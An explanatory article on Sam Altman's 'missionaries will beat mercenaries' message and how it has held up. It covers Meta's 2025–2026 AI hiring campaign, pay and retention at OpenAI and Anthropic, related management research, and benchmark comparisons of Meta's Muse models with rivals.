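# "Missionaries will beat mercenaries": Sam Altman's claim about AI talent, and how it has held up

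## What Altman told OpenAI's researchers

"Missionaries will beat mercenaries" is a prediction about which company will build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote it in an internal message on 30 June 2025, while Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was hiring away OpenAI researchers with very large pay offers. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable AI models. In Altman's usage, a missionary works at a lab mainly out of belief in its purpose, and a mercenary works wherever the pay is highest. The purpose he had in mind was OpenAI's stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

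### The message

That same Monday, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had named the first recruits to a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, several of them from OpenAI. Altman responded on Slack, a workplace chat system. The magazine WIRED obtained the message, and other outlets quoted it at length, most fully Shopifreaks in *Sam Altman blasts Mark Zuckerberg in more ways than one* (2025). Shopifreaks reported that the message went to all of OpenAI's researchers, while Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'*, called it company-wide. Shopifreaks' account seems more likely, since the pay review Altman promised was for research staff.

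Altman called Meta's conduct "somewhat distasteful" and played down the departures. He conceded that Meta had hired "a few great people" but said it had missed its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". He said he had lost track of how many people from OpenAI Meta had tried to hire as its chief scientist, and that Meta's methods would lead to "very deep cultural problems".

Altman first gave researchers financial reasons to stay. He said there was "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock" and, as Wilkins also reported in *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*, that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its whole research organisation. He then turned to purpose, which he introduced with "maybe more importantly than that". He said other companies wanted AGI as a means to some other end, while for OpenAI it was "our top thing, and always will be". He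 added that OpenAI cared about building it "in a good way", a safety claim that needs separate evidence.

Press reports have misplaced two of Altman's phrases. His promise to act "fairly and not just for people who Meta happened to target" concerned the pay review, but Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*, ran it straight on from his sentence about Meta's culture, where it makes little sense. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* presents "giant offers" as part of the message, but Altman had used the phrase earlier in June on his brother's podcast, *Uncapped*.

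### An older slogan

The contrast between missionaries and mercenaries predates Altman. John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and an early backer of Netscape and Amazon, used it in a speech in San Francisco on 31 March 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, Doerr said that missionaries lead the truly great ventures. In his account, mercenaries sprint, watch their competitors and worry about what they are entitled to, while missionaries run a marathon, watch their customers and want to contribute. Missionaries act from a desire "to make meaning", but "while recognizing the importance of money".

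Doerr took a harder line five years later, in a talk transcribed as Stanford eCorner's *Mercenaries and Missionaries* (2005). He credited part of the contrast to Randy Komisar's book *The Monk and the Riddle* and told students that anyone who starts a venture for the money will fail. He said they should find a mission they would take on "even if no one paid you anything for it", a test that few employees of any frontier lab would pass.

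Doerr was talking about founders, but Altman applied the words to employees. The difference matters because a founder owns a large part of the company and so has a strong reason to see it through, while a researcher has to decide again whether to stay each time a recruiter calls.

Techdirt's *John Doerr Regrets Remark* reports that Doerr came to regret calling the technology boom the largest legal creation of wealth in history, because the remark may have drawn mercenaries to Silicon Valley. Techdirt's writer pointed out that Doerr had gone on to fund a number of them.

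Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the other person usually linked to the phrase. The attribution is second-hand. Parekh wrote in *AI* that Huang had wanted missionaries rather than mercenaries "for years", but cited no speech or interview in which Huang used the words. Nvidia's low staff turnover is better documented. Fortune (2026) put it at 2.5% in fiscal 2025, a figure Huang offers as proof that his demanding culture works, and Parekh compared it with an average near 16% for the semiconductor industry.

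This striking gap may reflect pay as well as belief in a mission. Technology companies give staff much of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, meaning that employees come to own it in stages by staying. By Parekh's figures, Nvidia's share price rose 3,776% between 2019 and August 2024. Someone who left in those years would have given up unvested shares worth many times their value when Nvidia promised them, so a mercenary who cared only about money would have stayed too.

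### Four claims in one sentence

The slogan runs together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The simplest claim is that committed people stay longer, which can be tested by counting departures. It is wrong if labs with a strong sense of purpose lose people to higher bidders as fast as other labs do, or if they keep them only while the shares are rising. A few famous exits prove little either way. Better evidence would be each lab's retention rate (the share of people hired in a given period who are still there at its end) and the number of people it hires for each one who leaves.

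Altman's warning about culture rests on a separate claim, that committed people work better together. A team assembled by bidding that did good work without feuds or constant reorganisation would count against that claim. So would bitter conflict inside a lab whose staff believe in its mission, as had already happened at OpenAI. Its board fired Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, an episode he recalled in the message. People who care about a purpose can fall out over what it demands, so they have more to fight about than people who came for the salary.

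Pay and stated purpose also affect who applies and who stays, an effect known as sorting. Altman had come close to this claim on the podcast. As Stocktwits' *Sam Altman Says Meta Made 'Crazy,' 'Giant' Offers To Poach OpenAI Engineers* summarised it, recruits who are offered a huge guaranteed payment up front learn that the company is focusing on the payment and not on the work and the mission, and Altman doubted that this would "set up a great culture". The slogan further implies that such an offer will attract the wrong people. Refuting that would require showing that the researchers who accepted Meta's offers were as able and as committed as the colleagues who refused. Altman's remark that Meta had gone "quite far down" its list concerns only ability, and nobody outside Meta can check the list. The remark fits poorly with Nolan's account of the recruits, who include co-creators of OpenAI's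 o-series reasoning models and of GPT-4o's voice mode.

"Beat" here means that the lab with the missionaries will build better AI. This claim matters most to the companies and is the hardest to test, because a model depends on much besides staff, above all computing power. If a lab that recruited with high pay offers overtook OpenAI with similar resources, that would be strong evidence against Altman. Meta staying behind would be only weak evidence for him, because it was already behind before it made its hires. Jackson noted that its latest Llama models had underperformed. Altman also set no date, so his prediction could still come true after any number of bad years.

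The claims can come apart. Committed researchers might stay for a decade, get on well, and still lose to a rival with more chips.

### The message offers money too

Critics immediately noticed that Altman's message against mercenaries also included a pay review and a pitch for OpenAI's stock. Gizmodo's writer called the review "a stunning admission" and concluded that Altman had been forced "to play Meta's game". Jackson charged in a section heading that money from Meta counts as mercenary while money from OpenAI counts as mission, and argued that OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure and its work for the US Department of Defense suggested much the same corporate ambitions as Meta's. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended the company's pay, telling staff that talent this scarce "commands a significant market premium", according to Quartz. On that view, OpenAI was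 reviewing pay simply because it faced the same market.

Altman's text contains most of a decent answer to this. Raising pay for everyone differs from bidding for individuals. A lab that gives raises only to people with a rival offer encourages everyone else to seek one, whereas a general review lets people stop thinking about pay. The form of the pay matters as well. Altman wrote that "huge upside comes after huge success", and equity is worth a fortune if the company does well and far less if it does not, while a guaranteed sum pays out regardless. So a researcher who turns down guaranteed cash in favour of OpenAI shares is staking income on the company, which is at least some sign of belief in it.

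Both halves of Altman's answer have a weak point. OpenAI was in fact bidding for individuals. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told WIRED that he and Altman were working "around the clock" to talk to staff who had Meta offers, and Quartz reported that these efforts included last-minute counteroffers. Equity rewards belief in the company's share price, which is different from belief in its purpose. If Altman was right that OpenAI's stock had far more upside than Meta's, a mercenary with good judgement would also have stayed.

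The slogan could be true even if Altman were a hypocrite, and Doerr's missionaries had always expected to be paid. If missionaries take money too, they differ from mercenaries in how much less than the best outside offer they will accept to stay. Almost everyone would accept somewhat less. Gizmodo's writer thought that no mission could keep people from taking nine-figure offers, though a culture might. Altman was betting that the mission would keep enough of his researchers.

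### The Stanford start-up study

The closest thing to an earlier test is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from 1994 to June 2001. The firms were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees when they entered the sample. Interviewers asked founders whether they had started with a model of the organisation in mind, and coded the answers on what was supposed to bind employees to the firm, what the firm hired for, and how it controlled the work. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an early paper on 100 of the firms, found that the answers fell into a few recurring combinations. The main results on performance come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which covers founders' answers for 156 firms and distinguishes five models.

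| Founder's model | What binds staff | Hired for | Control | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Belonging ("love") | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 |

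The other 70 firms fitted none of the five. Altman's missionaries most resemble the staff of a commitment firm, but only loosely, since someone can love a company and its people without caring about its purpose. His mercenaries belong in the autocracy row. Under the star model, a firm recruits gifted people, gives them interesting problems and leaves them alone. That is a fair description of how people at an elite research lab, whether OpenAI's or Meta's, like to see their lab.

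Hannan and colleagues counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, vanished without trace or sold itself in circumstances that industry reports described as a failure. Of the 154 firms they could analyse, 28 (18%) failed. None of the firms founded on the commitment model did, but there were only eleven of them, and at an 18% failure rate, eleven firms picked at random would all survive about one time in nine. Commitment firms also reached the stock market sooner. At any given time, they were more than three times as likely as engineering firms to make an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public, after adjusting for industry, revenue and venture funding. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* presented this as a surprise, because one might have expected the star and engineering models to win in a place so dependent on technical talent.

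After the IPO the order changed. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those founded on the star model grew in market value about 6% a month faster than engineering firms. Commitment firms grew about 2% a month slower than engineering firms, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and autocracies about 5% slower. Compounded over three years, the star firms' lead is roughly eightfold, which is hard to believe as the effect of a founder's ideas about employment and surely owes something to the small number of star firms. Still, the pattern fits poorly with Altman's claim. Devotion was associated with surviving and going public, but the fastest growth afterwards was at firms that had recruited exceptional people and given them hard problems. In a race to build AGI, that growth may matter more. In Altman's favor, autocracies, which relied on money to bind their staff,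 did worst on the stock market, though only five founders in the sample had planned to run one.

*Walking the talk* (Burton and O'Reilly, 2004), a related study of high-technology start-ups, separated what leaders professed from how their firms treated staff. Commitment in either respect was associated with more IPOs and fewer failures, and each strengthened the benefit of the other. This suggests that professing a mission helps a company more when its employment practices match what its leaders say.

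The 2006 paper's strongest finding was that firms that had dropped the founder's model by the time the researchers sampled them later failed at about three times the rate of firms that had kept it. Among firms that went public, those that had changed models grew about 5% a month more slowly. Hiring a chief executive from outside without changing the model had no clear effect on either failure or growth. The damage to growth looked somewhat worse when the existing leadership changed the model, and Hannan and colleagues suggested that employees see this as a breach of trust by the people who had set the terms. Yet growth pushes firms towards changing models. Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company scales up, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI was growing fast, had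 recruited people on its purpose, and was starting to match Meta's money under the same chief executive who had promoted that purpose.

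## Meta's superintelligence lab: what the money bought

Meta had more reason than OpenAI to spend heavily on people in 2025, because its models had fallen behind. In April it released Llama 4, which developers found weaker than the published test results suggested. Meta had entered a specially tuned version on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers, and the version it gave developers ranked far lower. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) called the release "disastrous" and said it spurred Zuckerberg to rebuild his entire AI organisation.

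### The recruiting campaign

Zuckerberg recruited the lab's leaders first. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The deal brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta's new superintelligence team (O'Brien, 2025). Kan and colleagues regard the investment as little more than the price of hiring Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation lab. They add that Meta spent over $1 billion more to buy out the venture fund of Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who both also joined.

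Zuckerberg also recruited researchers in person. Bloomberg reported that he invited candidates to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Some of the most famous candidates, including the OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, turned him down, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree*.

When Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on 30 June, he named eleven researchers. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame. Zuckerberg's memo to staff credited the seven from OpenAI with work on most of its recent models:

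| Recruit | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | Co-created ChatGPT and GPT-4; led work on synthetic training data |
| Jiahui Yu | Led the perception team; co-created o3 and GPT-4o |
| Shuchao Bi | Co-created GPT-4o's voice mode |
| Hongyu Ren | Led a group refining models after their initial training |
| Trapit Bansal | Co-created the o-series reasoning models |
| Huiwen Chang | Co-created GPT-4o's image generation |
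| Ji Lin | Helped build o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, moved to Meta as well.

### Offers, denials and a break-in

Altman had said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses, and that none of his best people had accepted. Within two weeks, Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers. In *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, Nusca and Sternlicht (2025) took this as a sign that he was at least partly wrong.

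The $100 million figure is disputed. Beyer called it "fake news" (Ticong, 2025, *‘Not Sitting Idly By’*), while Meta's Andrew Bosworth said that only a handful of senior leaders ever saw numbers that high. His denial is narrow, since it allows that a few people did. The dispute is also partly about the form of the pay. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) described reported packages above $100 million that were typically spread over several years, rather than $100 million bonuses on arrival.

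Other reports gave higher figures, with The Verge citing packages of up to $300 million over four years, a number Meta disputes. Zuckerberg said that many of the reported specifics were inaccurate but conceded, according to AI News, that "it is a very hot market". All these figures are for reported offers, and neither Meta nor its recruits have confirmed what any individual was paid. The most cautious estimate comes from Palazzolo and Huang, in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, who expected the first group of 14 researchers to cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars, or tens of millions each.

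After the losses, Mark Chen told OpenAI staff in a memo that he felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He also promised new ways to reward top performers. According to Ticong, OpenAI's leaders warned that Meta might use OpenAI's company-wide week off to press people into quick decisions. OpenAI had planned the break amid reports that some of its staff were working up to 80 hours a week. This complicates the idea that the contest was purely between money and mission, because exhausted staff might want to leave even if they believed in the mission.

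Meta offered researchers computing power as well as money, and Zuckerberg argued in the same interview that having the most per researcher helped in "attracting the best people". This resembles the star model in the Stanford start-up study, in which companies keep gifted people by giving them interesting work. A researcher who moved to Meta for its chips was a mercenary only in a loose sense.

### Did the culture go wrong?

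Altman had warned that Meta's methods would cause deep cultural problems, and at first, departures from the lab seemed to support him. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. They were among at least three researchers who resigned within the lab's first two months, according to a WIRED report cited by Gizmodo. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, including engineers and a senior product leader. Zhao also nearly left, reportedly signing employment papers with OpenAI before Meta named him chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson responded that during intense recruiting, some people will decide to stay in their current jobs.

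Verma and Knight probably gave up a great deal of money by leaving so soon, so they can hardly have been the mercenaries Altman was warning about. Their return supports his claim that money alone does not hold people, but it weakens the claim about sorting, which implies that Meta's offers should have attracted people who would stay for the money. Some of the other departures have no bearing on the new recruits. Chaya Nayak, for example, had been at Meta for almost nine years when she left for OpenAI that August.

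Meta's repeated reorganisations are better evidence of trouble. In August 2025, less than two months after creating the lab, Meta split it into four groups for research, training, products and infrastructure. Wang admitted in an email to staff that reorganisations are disruptive but promised "more velocity over the long term". The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had also paused hiring for its AI division, which the company described as routine planning after a burst of recruitment. Forrester analyst Mike Proulx told Goldman that frequent changes of direction were inevitable in such a fast-moving field, while Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group expected the new team to need "a period of acclimation".

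Jiahui Yu left in 2026, as did one of three computing infrastructure specialists whom Meta had hired from OpenAI in April. Kan and colleagues attribute the specialist's exit to cultural problems in the infrastructure organisation. Few other departures have been linked so directly to culture. Kan and colleagues also describe a backlash among staff after Meta began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to gather training data. Meta responded by strengthening privacy protections and letting employees pause the tracker for 30 minutes. This was a real cultural problem, but it arose from how a large company treated its existing workforce, which is not what Altman had predicted.

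Meanwhile, people kept joining Meta's lab. Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun came from OpenAI. Joshua Gross, Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu came from the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The most telling arrival was Luke Metz, who joined in August 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that he had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026. He therefore chose Meta after recent experience of the supposed missionary lab and a year of news about Meta's troubles. He must have known the reputation of Meta's lab, though pay may have made up for a poor culture.

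The list of names rules out the strong version of Altman's warning, that a team assembled with money will fall apart, though it doesn't give a rate of turnover. MSL was disorderly and lost some valuable people, but it could still recruit from OpenAI.

### Andrew Tulloch's eleven months

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, is the best-known researcher to have refused Meta's money, and he later became one of the best-known to accept it. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had tried to buy the start-up and, when Murati declined, had approached its staff one by one. Tulloch turned down an offer that the newspaper said could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did exceptionally well. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called that description of the offer inaccurate and ridiculous.

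Tulloch joined Meta after all in October 2025, on terms that neither side disclosed. About eleven months later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he was leaving, citing one person briefed on the departure. Tulloch had worked in TBD Lab, the core research group, and had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant, which it had announced the day before. His reasons for leaving are unknown.

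Tulloch's refusal, acceptance and exit each have more than one explanation. The refusal looks like devotion, but he owned part of a young company that might have made him just as rich. The acceptance looks like a change of price, but he had spent most of his earlier career at Facebook and may have wanted to go back. The exit is the hardest to explain by greed. If his terms resembled the reported offer, he gave up most of the money by leaving in the first year. Staying until the launch suggests that he cared about finishing the work, unless a bonus depended on it. Critics and admirers of Altman's slogan have both had reason to cite Tulloch, but the known facts don't show which side his case supports.

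### The Muse models against their rivals

The prediction that Meta would lose is easier to check, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many test results into one score, its Intelligence Index. MSL's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it a score of 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The model led some tests on health and on handling images, but *Life After Llama* recorded weaker results in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks by itself. Kan and colleagues, however, found that two free Chinese models from about the same time beat it on most tests, and thought it could be called a step backwards for Meta.

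Version 1.1 followed in July. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that it tied with GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the index, at a low cost per task. Kan and colleagues judged it about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which had beaten the first Muse Spark in April. They had no plans to move any of their own work to version 1.1. Even on an optimistic view, they did not expect Meta to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year.

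On one measure, the Intelligence Index, it happened sooner. In early September Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, third in the world, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). A day later OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two models also performed about equally as coding agents. But Meta's lead was only one point, and the version of Muse Spark that scored 62 was available only to selected partners.

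In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gave the stronger model a score of 56, three points above GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, GPT-6 Astra ranked above Muse Wonder Full.

| Date (2026) | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark: 52 | GPT-5.4: higher | Claude Opus 4.6: higher |
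| 2–3 September | Muse Spark 1.3: 62 | GPT-6 Astra: 61 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 |
| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full: 56 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| 27 October | Muse Wonder Full: 50 at most | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| 17 November | No newer flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | Claude Fable 5.2: first |

Scores are comparable within a row but not always between rows, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests on 4 September and again on 27 October. The reversal is explained by the October change, when Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder coding and science tests and, for the first time, based most of the index on questions or answers that developers cannot see. OpenAI and Anthropic models then held the top five places, and a Google model came next with 50. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44.

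The obvious suspicion is that Meta had tuned its models to well-known tests, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Meta had little credibility on this point after Llama 4, and it tried to answer the charge in advance. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) plots results on the kinds of task Meta had trained for against results on kinds it had not, and reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. That is evidence of progress between two Meta models, but it does not show how either compares with a rival's. The score may instead have been lower because the new index gave more weight to science, one of OpenAI's strengths. Muse Wonder Full still led one test, of reasoning about long documents.

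By 17 November OpenAI had moved up to second place in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic and ahead of Google, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta stood out on price. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) showed that Muse Ember, a small model, reached that score at 14 cents a task, about a third of what Anthropic's equally capable Claude Haiku 5.5 cost. Meta's Muse assistant was also popular, and John Collison, the host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, suggested in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it might be the fastest-growing AI app so far. But Altman's prediction was about who would have the best model, and a company with billions of users can make an app popular without it.

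Meta has lost so far, but by much less than in 2025. For some weeks it was ahead of OpenAI on the usual measure, though behind Anthropic.

### Computing power, data and time

None of this reveals much about motives, because Meta changed much besides its staff at the same time.

The largest change was in computing power. Meta expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025, mainly on data centres and AI hiring. The hundreds of millions for the first researchers were less than 2% of that. Meta was building five data-centre clusters of at least a gigawatt each, and it trained Muse Wonder at the first, Prometheus in Ohio. Zuckerberg recalled on Cheeky Pint that Meta had to commit between $100 billion and $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models. If the models had been excellent, someone defending Altman's claim could reasonably have credited the computing power rather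 than the researchers Meta hired.

Meta also changed its data. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a checking program rewards the attempts that succeed. The tasks have to be realistic and difficult, and in May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write them full-time. Kan and colleagues consider this Meta's most underrated advantage. The engineers were mostly existing staff, not the famous recruits.

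Meta's late start, however, would have held back a lab of missionaries too. Meta dates its "ground-up overhaul" to about August 2025, so the team had to build new tools while its rivals improved models they already had. But Kan and colleagues estimate that, even on a conservative count, Meta's computing power for training is comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2026 and 2027. If Meta is still behind at the end of 2027, with similar resources and a settled team, people and culture will be a much more plausible explanation than they are now.

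### What happened to star analysts who changed employer

Older research offers a reason other than greed to expect expensive recruits to disappoint. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars were analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked among the best at covering an industry, based on votes by professional investors. The rankings came out every year, so the researchers could compare stars who changed banks with those who stayed.

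Star analysts who switched banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was sharpest for those who moved alone or to a bank with weaker research capabilities. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks recovered after about two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or took colleagues with them, showed no significant decline. Apparently, colleagues and the bank's support had contributed to the work investors admired in these stars.

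This suggests that Meta was right to hire in groups. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai were an established team, and many of the other recruits had built OpenAI models together. But they joined people from Google, Anthropic and Scale who had different habits. They also left a lab with better models and tools than Meta's, and that kind of move hurt analysts most. Meta's computing power may have offset some of the disadvantage.

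The comparison is imperfect in other ways. Analysts publish under their own names, but hundreds of people contribute to an AI model, so nobody can measure one researcher's decline. Teams that move together may also be unusually good. Putting many stars on one team can also cause problems. Fortune (2025) cited a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which results became marginally worse once a team had too many high performers.

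The study only partly supports Altman's slogan. It gives a reason to doubt that Meta could acquire OpenAI's abilities simply by hiring its people. But the difficulty comes from losing colleagues and familiar tools, and a missionary who changed labs would lose those too.

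## Pay, purpose and turnover at OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman's claim that committed people stay longer is easier to check than his prediction about who will build the best AI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly out of concern about safety, and both companies appeal to a mission when recruiting. In response to Meta's offers, OpenAI raised pay several times, while Anthropic refused to match individual offers.

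### OpenAI's raises

The pay review Altman had promised led to bonuses within six weeks. In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, he announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*). It went to about 1,000 people, roughly a third of the company. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*, top researchers would get several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, which gave people a reason to stay. People Matters quoted Altman as saying he intended to "keep increasing comp".

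As Altman had promised, the award probably reached many people whom Meta had never approached, but it still divided staff by what rivals would pay for them. OpenAI had also tried to outbid a competitor before Zuckerberg started calling its researchers. When its co-founder Ilya Sutskever left and started Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI reportedly offered researchers who might follow him retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

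Most of the money came as shares. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, and totalled 46.2% of revenue (Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, citing The Wall Street Journal). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put the average at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public. Individual pay varies widely, since OpenAI pays researchers far more than most other staff.

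OpenAI also let new staff own their shares sooner. Companies usually make recruits wait a year before any equity vests, a period known as a cliff. OpenAI had halved the wait to six months in April 2025, before Meta's campaign, and abolished it in December, so new staff now earn equity from their first day (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the stated purpose was to let recruits take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. The change helps with recruitment, but it also lets people who leave within months keep equity they would otherwise have lost. A cliff discourages people who expect to leave that soon, and OpenAI removed it while its chief executive was warning about mercenaries.

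### The Thinking Machines founders

OpenAI has hired staff away from a smaller rival, much as Meta did from OpenAI. Mira Murati had hired about 20 OpenAI staff before she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three of the start-up's founding team: Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. The circumstances of Zoph's departure are disputed. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hires, told colleagues that Zoph had said he was thinking of leaving two days before Murati fired him, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns.

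A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and called OpenAI's packages "insane". This is one anonymous opinion, and staff had other reasons to leave. Young labs struggle to get enough chips, their employees may wait years to turn shares into cash, and some of Murati's staff had found Thinking Machines' product plans unclear.

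The founders may have returned for the money, but not all of them stayed long. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph left again in June after five months, and neither side has explained why. He left before he would have reached even the six-month vesting cliff that OpenAI had abolished, though as a senior recruit he may well have had special terms. Metz went to Meta in August, his third frontier lab in eight months according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

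Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left Thinking Machines in July, saying that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining to work on using AI to build better AI (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that she had wanted a more focused job than a co-founder's. Someone who changes labs for these reasons fits neither Altman's "missionaries" nor his "mercenaries".

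Google had paid even more, over $2 billion, to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, and part of his start-up's team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that he left in June 2026. Altman is poorly placed to cite his departure as proof that money does not buy loyalty, because Shazeer left for OpenAI.

### Anthropic refuses to bid

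Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also answered Meta's offers on Slack, but he told staff that the company would not compromise its "principles of fairness" by responding to individual offers. Anthropic assigns every recruit to a level that determines their pay, and candidates cannot negotiate it. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Amodei argued on a podcast that if Zuckerberg throws a dart at a board and hits someone's name, that person does not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague.

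Amodei called the episode "a unifying moment" and said that Anthropic had lost far fewer people than other companies, "not for lack of trying" on Meta's part. He also made Altman's argument about sorting, but more cautiously. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports him saying that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission" and that he suspected "selection effects" in who accepted. Zuckerberg's first list of recruits fits his account, with one person from Anthropic and seven from OpenAI, although OpenAI was larger and so had more people to lose.

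In August 2025, on Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, Amodei attributed Anthropic's retention to belief in both the mission and the equity. Anthropic was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion. A year later it was aiming to go public at $2 trillion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Ignoring dilution (the shrinking of each holding as a company issues new shares), a stake worth $10 million at the first valuation would be worth about $118 million at the second. Refusing even a nine-figure offer from Meta to keep such a stake could have been a good investment, so staying at Anthropic, as at OpenAI, may have shown faith in the shares rather than in the mission.

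### Who stayed

The venture capital firm SignalFire produced the earlier estimates of turnover, using public LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (SignalFire, 2025). Press reports often described these as rates for people hired over the past two years, a measure that would tend to give higher figures because recent recruits have had less time to leave.

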